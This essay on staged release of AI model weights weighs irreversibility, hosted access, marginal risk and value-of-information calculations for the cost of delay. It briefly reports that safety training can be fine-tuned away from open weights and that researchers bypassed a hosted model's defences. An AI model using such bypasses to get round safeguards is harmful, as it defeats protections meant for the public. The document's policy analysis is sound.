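# When Is Another Stage Worth the Wait? Staged Release of AI Model Weights, the Value of Information and the Costs of Delay

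## What staged release is, and what cannot be undone

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, with time between them, instead of all at once. A developer may start with a smaller version of the model, or give access to a small group of users, and go further only after a period of testing and observation. The practice matters most when the last step is to publish the model's weights, because the developer cannot undo that step.

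Weights are the numerical parameters that hold what a trained model has learned and, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), define how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but people can copy the finished weights like any other large file. A model whose weights anyone may download is an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, which is usually wrong because most developers don't release the training data and code.

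### The choice in front of a developer

A developer with a finished model has four broad options. It can withhold the model from everyone outside the company. It can offer hosted access, keeping the model on its own servers and letting people use it through an app, a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). It can release the model in stages. Or it can go straight to full release and put the weights of its most capable version online for anyone to download.

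Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and made staged release one of them. This is a little odd, because a staged release moves a model through the other levels. Solaiman notes that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI first released in stages, may now count simply as downloadable.

Which option fits depends on how dangerous the model is. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into three risk zones. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, produced the framework together. It recommends full release for models in the green zone and withholding those in the red zone. The hard decisions concern the yellow zone, where the risk is real but might turn out to be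 tolerable. For these models, the framework recommends staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, or hosting the model while its developer evaluates whether to publish the weights.

### Two meanings of staging

Staged release first meant releasing smaller versions of a model before larger ones. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. Each release put weights on the internet permanently, so the protection came from the early versions being weaker than the last.

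Today, staged release more often means staging by access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as opening a model to progressively larger groups, so that problems can surface before the model is widely available. A technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described a typical order in which research papers and the general architecture come first, then an API or a test page, and the weights last.

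Z.ai followed roughly this order with its model GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got the model first, wider access and an API came next, and the weights came last. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Two weeks is short by the standard Solaiman suggests. She found no agreed time frame for staged releases, but judged that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes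 months or years.

People also use the term "staged release" when a developer has no plans to publish a model's weights. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, and described this as a short-term step towards broader availability, according to a Reuters article carried by TechCentral. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can reverse any step and continues to learn after launch, whereas one that plans to publish them has to learn whatever it needs before the final step.

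The two senses also differ in what a developer can learn. When a developer publishes a small version first, it sees how the public uses unrestricted weights, but that version is weaker than the model it is worried about. Partners given early access test the actual model, but they are selected and observed, and may behave quite differently from the people who download it later. In both senses, a stage is one of these steps and the waiting period after it.

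### Why publication is irreversible

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. Tse and colleagues count this asymmetry among the defining features of open-weight risk, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also treats the release of weights as irreversible.

The most obvious reason a release of model weights cannot be undone is that copies persist. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people look for models, can delete a model from their pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that this is a significant barrier for casual misusers. But it does little to stop a determined person if someone has already saved the file on a private machine or posted it elsewhere.

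Safeguards can also be removed. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues review research showing that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training. An attacker does not even have to collect the examples, because the safety-trained model will write them if prompted in the right way. Researchers have also defeated leading methods of "unlearning", which are supposed to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. People who want to misuse a model do not each need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everybody else.

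Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is a more durable defence, because the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that filtering resists harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. However, a user can still give the model the missing information at the time of use. Filtering must also happen before training, so a developer that discovers a dangerous capability during a stage would have to train again on filtered data.

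Finally, the developer has no log of how people use downloaded copies. A host can monitor use, set limits on it, investigate abuse, revoke an account, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses each of these powers over every copy that someone downloads. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and it cannot see the misuse that might have shown that a correction was necessary.

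### What a host can still do

Events in June 2026 showed how much control hosted access preserves. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, was for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

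Access came back in steps. The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were around 100 of them. On June 30 the government lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new safeguard. The order had followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's defences and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) against this technique, and the company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it works in over 99% of attempts. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

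If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the order three days later could not have stopped anyone who had already downloaded them, and the new classifier would have protected only people who chose to run it. Even when a model is hosted, switching it off cannot recall the answers that users have already received. It also hurts people who did nothing wrong, and Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people had access to. The ability to withdraw a model is valuable, but whoever decides when to use it may decide badly.

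A developer can also lose the control that hosting gives. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days later. She also considers limits on who may download a model technically unreliable, because researchers share files with colleagues. Giving the weights to a few hundred approved people is therefore partly irreversible, whatever the terms of access.

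### The limits of irreversibility

Published models need not all pose the same permanent danger, because someone who has the weights still needs the hardware to run them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated what a user would have needed in early 2025 to run two large open-weight models on their own machines. Even a compressed form of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B required at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. The processors for DeepSeek v3 cost $256,000. Tse and colleagues conclude that, for now, mainly well-resourced actors can misuse the largest open-weight models.

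The barrier is lower than those prices suggest. Users can rent processors by the hour instead of buying them. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation. Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 that runs on a personal computer, though it is less capable than the original. Hardware costs therefore slow the spread of a capability and limit who can use it at first, but they don't restore the developer's control.

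The other qualification is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. If a new open-weight model only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to obtain elsewhere, its marginal risk is small, however alarming those abilities look in isolation. Anthropic made this argument in June. Its tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

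Marginal risk changes over time. A model that has no close substitute on the day of its release may be one of many a year later, and its continued availability then adds little to what an attacker can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI published in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model in a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. If those scores reflect real ability, someone looking for such help could already get about as much from other models. Publication is still irreversible in such a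 case, but it adds less risk.

There are two reasons for caution. First, harm done before the substitutes arrive cannot be undone. Second, every release raises the baseline against which people judge the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available, so claims of low marginal risk are often based on less measurement than they seem to be.

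### What waiting costs and what it may buy

Because publication cannot be undone, a developer would always wait if waiting had no drawbacks, but it has several. During the delay, people who would have adapted the model to a minority language, run it on confidential records or studied its inner workings must do without it. A rival may release a comparable model first, perhaps with less care. Outsiders may also reproduce the model from published research or obtain a leaked copy, ending the delay without the developer's consent.

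In return, waiting may provide information, since a test or an incident during the stage may reveal a danger that changes the developer's decision. It may also give people time to prepare, for instance when defenders use early access to repair software before attackers have the same model.

Neither benefit is certain. People may learn nothing from a stage, and defenders may not use the extra weeks, but the losses from delay grow either way. A developer who has finished one stage therefore needs to work out when another is worth the delay.

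## How to calculate the value of one more stage

A stage can improve the outcome only if the developer might learn something from it that changes the decision. Doctors apply the same rule to diagnostic tests, which are useful only when the result is likely to affect the patient's treatment, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. If a developer intends to publish the weights whatever happens during the stage, even careful testing will teach it nothing it can use.

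The developer first identifies its default, the choice it would make if it could learn nothing more. It then works out its best choice after each result the stage might produce, and averages the values of those choices, weighted by how likely each result is. The value of information is this average minus the value of the default.

### Choosing without more information

Suppose a developer has finished a model. Full release is worth 100 points if the model is safe and −600 points if it is dangerous. Withholding it is worth 0 either way. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to supply them, but they show how the parts of the decision fit together.

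In the lower-risk case, the developer believes there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Release then has a 90% chance of gaining 100 points and a 10% chance of losing 600, so it is worth 90 − 60 = 30 points on average. That is better than 0, so a developer who could learn nothing more should release. In the higher-risk case, the chance of danger is 20%, so release is worth 80 − 120 = −40 points on average, and the developer should withhold.

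Somewhere between 10% and 20%, the two choices are equally good. This point is the decision threshold, and a short formula gives it:

decision threshold = benefit if safe ÷ (benefit if safe + harm if dangerous)

Here the threshold is 100 ÷ 700, or about 14.3%. Publishing a dangerous model loses six times as many points as withholding a safe one, so the developer should release only if it thinks the model is more than six times as likely to be safe as dangerous. A larger harm would lower the threshold, to 10% if a dangerous release lost 900 points and to 5% if it lost 1,900.

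Pauker and Kassirer introduced this threshold in medicine in 1975 as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes it as a trade-off between leaving a sick patient untreated and treating someone who doesn't have the disease. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is still no consensus on the best way to determine the threshold, and that it varies with the weight individual doctors and patients give to each risk. AI developers have much less experience with such decisions, so they should expect at least as much disagreement.

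Part of the difficulty is that benefits and harms have to be measured on the same scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) suggests a way to do this, using the example of a clinic director who is considering a new drug with unpleasant side effects. The director can ask how many more patients the drug would have to cure before he would accept the side effects, and then count the side effects as that number of lost cures. A developer can similarly ask how large the benefits would have to be before it would accept a given chance of a given harm. Its answer may favor release too much, however, because most of the people a dangerous model would hurt are outside the company.

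### The value of perfect information

No stage can be worth more than learning for certain whether the model is dangerous. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the value of this knowledge the expected value of perfect information. To calculate it, the developer works out, for each possible truth about the model, how much better it would do by knowing that truth than by sticking with its default choice. It then averages these improvements, weighted by probability.

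In the lower-risk case, the developer releases by default. Learning that the model is safe would not change that decision, so it is worth 0 points. Learning that the model is dangerous would prevent the release and save 600 points. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, so perfect information is worth 60 points on average. Comparing totals gives the same figure. A developer who knew the truth would release only if the model was safe and would average 90 points, 60 more than the 30 it expects from releasing now.

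Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped to found decision analysis, described perfect information as the services of a clairvoyant. His 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*) argues that no real experiment is worth more than the clairvoyant's services would be. He compared this limit to the Carnot engine, an ideal engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. In the lower-risk case, a testing programme that cost the equivalent of more than 60 points would therefore be a mistake even if it could never give a wrong answer.

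The value of information also depends on what the developer can do with it. Howard analyzed a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet learning the rival bid was worth 27 times as much as learning its own costs, because the company could use it to decide whether to compete and what to bid. A developer can similarly learn a great deal from a stage that has little value. Learning how popular a model will be, or which languages its users prefer, may be useful in other ways, but it doesn't help the developer decide whether publication is safe.

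### The value of an imperfect stage

Testers in a real stage may miss a danger or mistake a harmless incident for evidence of one. Suppose the hypothetical developer can run a stage with a power of 50%, meaning it would produce a warning in half of the cases where the model was dangerous. It would also produce a false warning in 5% of the cases where the model was safe. Assume for now that the results arrive immediately.

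If the developer withholds after a warning and releases otherwise, there are four possible outcomes in the lower-risk case.

| | Warning: the developer withholds | No warning: the developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 4.5% chance, worth 0 | 85.5% chance, worth +100 |
| Dangerous model | 5% chance, worth 0 | 5% chance, worth −600 |

On average these outcomes are worth 85.5 − 30 = 55.5 points. Releasing at once is worth 30, so the stage is worth 25.5. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the expected value of sample information, because they were thinking of samples drawn from a production line or a group of patients. The stage's value is less than half the 60 points that perfect information would be worth.

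The stage gains 30 points on average by preventing half of the dangerous releases, but loses 4.5 because its false warnings stop some safe ones. A developer therefore has more to gain from catching more dangers than from reducing false warnings. Raising the stage's power from 50% to 60% would add 6 points, while eliminating every false warning would add only 4.5.

A warning raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 53%. The test produces warnings ten times as often for dangerous models as for safe ones, but safe models are nine times as common, so nearly half of all warnings are false. The developer should still withhold after a warning, because 53% is far above the threshold of 14.3%. When there is no warning, the probability of danger falls to about 5.5%.

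In 90.5% of cases, there is no warning and the developer releases the model as it would have without the stage, so the stage appears to have been unnecessary. All of the value comes from the other 9.5%. Howard found a similar pattern when he returned to his bidding company in a 1967 paper. Information about the company's own costs was valuable on average, but it had a 59% chance of making no difference to profit and a 22% chance of reducing it. A developer therefore can't use the outcome of one release to judge whether a stage was a good idea. The stage may have been worth running even if nothing happened, and withholding a model that was in fact safe may have been the right decision given what the developer knew.

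Testing also takes money and staff time. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of collecting information from its value and call the result the expected net gain. Researchers now use this approach to plan medical trials. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* explains that recruiting more patients reduces the risk of adopting the wrong treatment, and that planners can compare this benefit with the cost of recruiting them. For a developer of a leading model, staff time and computing may be small expenses compared with the cost of delay.

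### Evidence that is too weak to matter

Whether a warning is a good reason to withhold the weights depends on how much more often the stage produces warnings for dangerous models than for safe ones.

In the lower-risk case, the average benefit from a safe release is 90 points and the average harm from a dangerous one is 60. If the developer withholds after every warning, it avoids a share of the 60 points equal to the stage's power. It also gives up a share of the 90 points equal to the rate of false warnings. The stage is useful only if the harm avoided is larger:

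60 × power > 90 × rate of false warnings

A warning therefore changes this decision only if it is more than 1.5 times as likely when the model is dangerous (the power) as when it is safe (the rate of false warnings). Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities a likelihood ratio.

Suppose that a weaker stage produces warnings for 7% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. This ratio, 1.4, is too low because a warning raises the probability of danger only from 10% to about 13.5%, still below the threshold of 14.3%. The developer should therefore release whether or not it sees a warning, so the stage has no value, even if it is free and takes no time. A developer that withheld the model after a warning, out of caution, would average 29.7 points, slightly less than the 30 it would average without the stage.

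The ratio matters more than the number of warnings. A stage that produced warnings for 50% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones would be worth nothing here because its ratio is only 1.25. A stage that caught only 7% of dangerous models but produced false warnings for just 1% of safe ones would be worth 3.3 points. This is a reason to decide in advance what will count as a warning. During a public trial of a popular model, somebody will almost certainly report something alarming. If people would have made similar reports about a safe model, those reports shouldn't change the developer's decision.

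Weak signals can matter in combination. Two independent signals with a ratio of 1.4 each have a combined ratio of 1.96, which is enough to change the decision in the lower-risk case. The combined ratio will be lower if both signals come from the same mistaken assumption or the same small group of testers. Howard found a similar benefit from combining information in his bidding problem, where learning both unknowns together was worth slightly more than the sum of the values of learning each alone.

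### When the default is to withhold

In the higher-risk case, where the chance of danger is 20%, the developer will withhold the weights unless it learns something reassuring. A warning wouldn't change that plan, so the stage can change the decision only if it ends without one. The stage's value depends on how reassuring the absence of a warning is.

The stage with 50% power and 5% false warnings is still useful. If the model is safe, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing no warning and releasing it, which adds 76 points to the expected value. If the model is dangerous, the developer has a 50% chance of releasing it by mistake, which subtracts 60. The stage is therefore worth 16 points compared with withholding the model. After a clean result, the probability of danger is about 11.6%, just low enough to justify release. Perfect information would be worth 80 points, because the developer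 would release every safe model and no dangerous ones.

The power of the stage matters much more here than it did in the lower-risk case. A stage that never produces false warnings but detects only 10% of dangerous models is worth 6 points at a 10% risk, because any warning proves danger and the developer would otherwise have released. At a 20% risk the same stage is worth nothing. A clean result is almost as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so the developer should still withhold the model after seeing one. For a clean result to justify release, the power would have to exceed one third with no false warnings, or about 37% with 5% false warnings. A developer that relies on a clean result therefore needs a good estimate of the stage's power, which is harder to obtain than a count of incidents.

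The stage with 50% power and 5% false warnings is useful if the initial probability of danger is between about 1.6% and 24.1%. Below that range, the developer should release even after a warning, and above it, the developer should withhold even after a clean result. Doctors use similar limits. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer identified one probability of disease below which a test is not worth doing and another above which the doctor should treat without it. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a similar rule from economics, in which a firm considering a new technology should adopt it if the expected benefit is high, reject it if it is low, and gather information in between.

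Weaker evidence narrows the range. For the stage with warning rates of 7% and 5%, it runs only from about 10.6% to 14.5%. Information is most useful to a developer close to its threshold, where even a small change in belief can change the decision.

The default also determines whether a stage makes release more or less likely. In the lower-risk case, the stage reduces the chance of publication from 100% to 90.5%, and the chance of publishing a dangerous model from 10% to 5%. In the higher-risk case, it raises the chance of publication from 0 to 86%, and the chance of publishing a dangerous model from 0 to 10%. Staging therefore reduces danger only if the developer would otherwise have released the model. If the developer would otherwise have withheld it, the stage lets the public benefit from a model that is probably safe, but also adds some danger.

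Some people will object to that exchange even though the average result is positive, because the people who benefit may not be the people who suffer. Howard himself raised this objection to calculations about risks to life. In a 1980 paper in the same collection, he argues that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent, and he proposes a ceiling on the risk that anyone can impose. A defender of release could reply that withholding a safe model also affects people who never agreed to it, but most people see a difference between failing to provide a benefit and exposing someone to harm. A developer that accepts Howard's principle would have to check that the chance of a dangerous release at the higher-risk stage is within a set limit, as well as that the average result is above zero.

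### The cost of delay

The calculation so far assumes that a stage's results arrive immediately. In practice, collecting information takes time and postpones the decision. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, which deals with toxicity tests for chemicals, accounts for this delay by valuing each test's information at the time it arrives, when it may be worth less than it is today.

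Suppose each month of waiting reduces the remaining benefits and harms of release by 10%. The benefits shrink because people go without the model in the meantime and newer models make it less useful. Waiting also reduces the harms, because attackers gain access to other tools with similar abilities. Release would have 90% of its original effect after one month, 81% after two months and about 53% after six.

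In the lower-risk case, the developer could have 30 points by releasing now. With the stage it can expect 55.5 points, reduced by 10% for each month it takes. The two are equal after about 5.8 months:

55.5 × 0.9^5.8 ≈ 30

Only a shorter stage is better than immediate release. Even perfect information would justify waiting at most about 10.4 months, because by then the 90 points it offers would have shrunk to 30.

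The higher-risk developer, by contrast, withholds by default, which is worth 0 however long the delay. A longer delay shrinks the 16 points it can expect from the stage, but never below 0. The table shows how much each developer gains from a stage compared with its default.

| Length of the stage | Gain at 10% risk (default: release) | Gain at 20% risk (default: withhold) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate result | 25.5 | 16.0 |
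| 1 month | 20.0 | 14.4 |
| 3 months | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| 6 months | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 months | −14.3 | 4.5 |

The higher-risk developer therefore loses nothing by delaying, because by default it wouldn't release the model. A quick answer is still better than a slow one, because the gain shrinks as the stage gets longer and would eventually fall below the expense of running it.

Delay therefore doesn't fit neatly into Raiffa and Schlaifer's formula, which subtracts the cost of collecting information from the result of the final decision. Subtracting it this way is correct only if the cost doesn't depend on that decision. This is true of a laboratory fee, because the developer pays the same amount whatever it decides later, but the cost of delay does depend on the decision. If the developer eventually withholds the model, it has lost nothing by waiting, unless it would have released the model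 without the stage.

Arguments about whether to wait often overlook that the loss from waiting depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Someone who complains that a stage deprives the public of months of benefit assumes that the developer would otherwise have released the model immediately. Someone who thinks the model too dangerous to release on present evidence will see no such loss. The two may agree about the value of the benefits, the size of the harm and the quality of the tests, and still disagree about how much is lost by waiting because one puts the probability of danger at 10% and the other at 20%. More data on the monthly benefit of releasing the weights would not settle their disagreement.

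A developer therefore has to commit to an estimate of the initial danger. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that when each round of evidence has a substantial cost of its own, the decision to collect any always depends critically on what the decision maker believed beforehand. They call it a "vital and unavoidable responsibility" to form that belief as accurately as possible, even for someone who wishes there were more evidence. A developer may reasonably feel unable to choose between 10% and 20%, but whether it should hurry depends on which estimate it uses.

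A delay also narrows the range of risks for which a stage is useful, by raising the lower limit. If the stage with 50% power and 5% false warnings took three months, that limit would rise from 1.6% to about 7.5%. A developer that put its model's risk below that should release at once, because the benefits lost to the delay would outweigh the harm avoided. The upper limit would remain at 24.1%, because developers near it would withhold the model if there were no stage, so the delay would not reduce their benefits.

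The default in this calculation is the developer's best choice on present information, even if the developer would actually do something else. Suppose company policy forbids the release of any model that has not gone through a stage. Compared with that policy, a stage for the lower-risk model is worth 55.5 points, which makes any delay seem acceptable. But 30 of those points come from meeting the policy's condition for a release that was already worthwhile. When deciding whether to run the stage, the developer should count only the 25.5 points that come from the information.

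### How far the limit depends on the assumptions

The limit of 5.8 months depends heavily on how quickly the effects of release fade. If they faded by 5% a month instead of 10%, the lower-risk developer could wait about 12 months. At 20%, it could wait less than three months. A rival's release could cause a sudden loss instead of a gradual one.

The calculation also assumes that benefits and harms shrink at the same rate, which may be wrong. If the benefits shrank by 10% a month while the harm stayed the same, the limit would fall to about 3.4 months, because a dangerous model that the stage failed to detect would do as much damage as it would have done without the delay. If the harm shrank faster than the benefits, for example because defenders used the time to prepare, the developer could wait longer and might gain something even if it learned nothing from the stage.

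Finally, the calculation treats release as final because published weights cannot be recalled. A developer that could recall them might do better to release immediately, watch what happened and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. Health authorities face a milder version of this problem, since they can stop paying for a medicine that turns out badly. Even so, *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* notes that a decision to adopt a new medicine can be costly or difficult to reverse, and may also remove the manufacturer's incentive to supply more evidence.

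### Waiting while the model is available

The calculation so far applies to a delay in which the public gets nothing until the weights are released. If the developer offers hosted access during the stage, people can use the model while they wait and forgo only the extra benefit of having the weights.

Suppose that, if the model is safe, hosted access supplies a fifth of the benefit that releasing the weights would bring. Suppose also that hosting a dangerous model does no good and no harm, because the developer blocks the misuse, and that the developer ends the service if a warning appears. These assumptions favour hosting, since no developer blocks all misuse. Under them, the lower-risk developer does better to wait than to publish at once as long as the wait is under about 10.8 months. Without hosted access, the limit is 5.8 months.

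If hosted access supplies half of the benefit, there is no limit. Hosting a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous would be worth 45 points even if the developer never published the weights, while immediate release is worth only 30. The best default is then to continue hosting, so the lower-risk developer, like the higher-risk one, loses nothing by waiting for the result of a stage. In this example, hosting becomes the better default once it supplies more than a third of the benefit.

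A developer therefore has to estimate how much of the benefit depends on having the weights. The share may be small for a person who wants help with an essay and can use the model through a website. It is much larger for a researcher who studies the model's inner workings or a hospital with confidential records. An average across all users can make the loss from delay seem negligible, even though most of it falls on the people who need the weights.

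## The case for waiting to learn

People who favour staging as a way to learn point out that a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back. Economists have studied similar choices about forests, roads and factories since the 1970s.

### OpenAI's reasoning in 2019

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the smallest. Larger versions tended to write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI worried more about their misuse. Publishing the smallest version first allowed time to analyze the risks, and findings from the smaller models could inform what OpenAI did with the larger ones.

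OpenAI had several ways to learn during the stages. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns, because attackers might discuss a tool there before using it. The company also gave research partners access to larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through an interface that returned text but not the weights. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. In May 2019 OpenAI published samples of text from all four sizes, so outsiders could train detectors on the largest model's output six months before they could download the model.

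This plan only partly meets the previous section's test, that a result must be able to change the decision. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that evidence of real misuse would affect the timing of release. But they also thought that motivated people could reproduce the full model even if OpenAI never released it, because the company had already described it and published a smaller version. OpenAI's findings could therefore have more effect on when it published the model than on whether the capability spread.

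Later advocates, such as Concordia AI and Z.ai with their advice on hosting yellow-zone models, apply the same reasoning to the full-size model.

### Why ignoring future learning favours release

The economic theory behind waiting comes from a problem about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it, when development is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. Fisher restated their argument in a simple two-period form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). An owner who preserves the land in the first period learns at the start of the second how valuable each use will be and can then choose between them, whereas an owner who develops it in the first period has no choice left to make.

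A careless analyst might replace the uncertain future benefits with their averages and pick the best plan at once. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts had done this, himself included. The shortcut gives the right value for developing now, because the owner could not use new information anyway. But it undervalues preservation, as a comparison of two quantities shows:

value of waiting with learning = average of (the better choice in each case)

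value of waiting without learning = the better of (the average for each choice)

The upper quantity is always at least as large as the lower one. In the previous section's lower-risk case, with perfect information, they are 90 and 30 points. Ignoring future learning therefore makes waiting look worse than it is and the irreversible choice look better by comparison.

Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) reached the same conclusion using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no special dislike of risk. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger's *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996) reports strong support in a laboratory experiment for Henry's prediction that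 people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today.

Arrow and Fisher named the advantage of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information that a decision maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. The name distinguishes it from an older idea of option value that depends on people's dislike of risk. Economists who study business investment use "option value" in a third, slightly different sense. Fisher argued that quasi-option value and the business version were formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguished them. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits, while the business version is the net value of waiting when one expects to learn.

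In the invented example, a lower-risk developer that runs a one-month stage can expect 50 points if it acts on the result and 27 if it ignores the result and releases anyway. The quasi-option value is the difference, 23 points. Releasing today is worth 30 points, so the net value of waiting is only 20. If the stage lasts six months, the quasi-option value is still about 13.6 points, but the developer would do slightly better to release at once. Quasi-option value is never negative, so a positive value does not by itself show that a stage is worth the delay.

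The value of waiting to learn, called quasi-option value, is hard to gauge in practice, and the OECD found few estimates of it. One study of tropical forests in Costa Rica concluded that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than valuing the forests properly. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. A developer is therefore unlikely to find a standard percentage to add to its own calculation.

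### The bad-news principle

Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked which kinds of information make an investor wait. His working paper, Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, assumes that an investment is permanent and that relevant information keeps arriving whether or not the investor commits. In each period the investor can commit or wait, and waiting makes the project more expensive. The investor should commit only if

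cost of delay > chance that waiting would reveal a mistake × average size of the mistake revealed

In the lower-risk case, this rule gives the same value as comparing all four outcomes did in the previous section. The stage has a 9.5% chance of producing a warning, and release after a warning would lose about 268 points on average. The stage is therefore worth 9.5% of 268, or 25.5 points. The developer should release at once only if the delay would lose more than that.

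Good news does not appear in the rule. Suppose the benefit of a safe release were equally likely to be 80 or 120 points, instead of a certain 100. The lower-risk developer would release in either case, so it gains nothing by waiting to find out which. Now suppose the harm of a dangerous release is 800 points instead of 600. Immediate release is still worthwhile, at 10 points on average, but learning the truth is worth 80 points instead of 60. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, credits the 1983 version of Bernanke's paper with formulating this idea as the "Bad News Principle".

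Bernanke shows that an investor may be right to go ahead with a project of small expected value while postponing one with a far larger expected value, because more bad news could still emerge about the second. A developer therefore can't justify immediate release just by showing that the expected benefits are enormous.

A stage justifies the wait only if it can reveal a particular danger before it ends. Uncertainty alone isn't enough. Bernanke notes that uncertainty doesn't affect when to invest if nobody expects that uncertainty to shrink soon. A developer may be deeply unsure how open weights will affect politics over the next decade, but a six-week stage will hardly reduce that uncertainty.

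A developer that is ready to publish should hold back only if it gets bad news, while the higher-risk developer is already holding back and can't ever publish unless it gets good news.

Bernanke's model also covers investments made in parts, which brings it closer to staged release. The investor can add to a holding at any time but can never reduce it. The best policy is to keep adding until the cost of waiting equals the chance that the holding will prove too large, multiplied by what the investor would then pay to undo the last addition. OpenAI faced the same kind of choice with GPT-2, because each larger version added to what the public permanently had, and the company could stop at any size.

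The parallel supports starting small, but it doesn't show that expecting to learn more always calls for a smaller first step. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that some results about option value need changing when there are many possible levels of development rather than all or nothing. The value of a partial release also depends on what people can learn from it about the rest. A small language model may reveal how people use generated text, yet be too weak to show whether a larger one can help someone attack a computer network.

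### How far the benefit must exceed the cost

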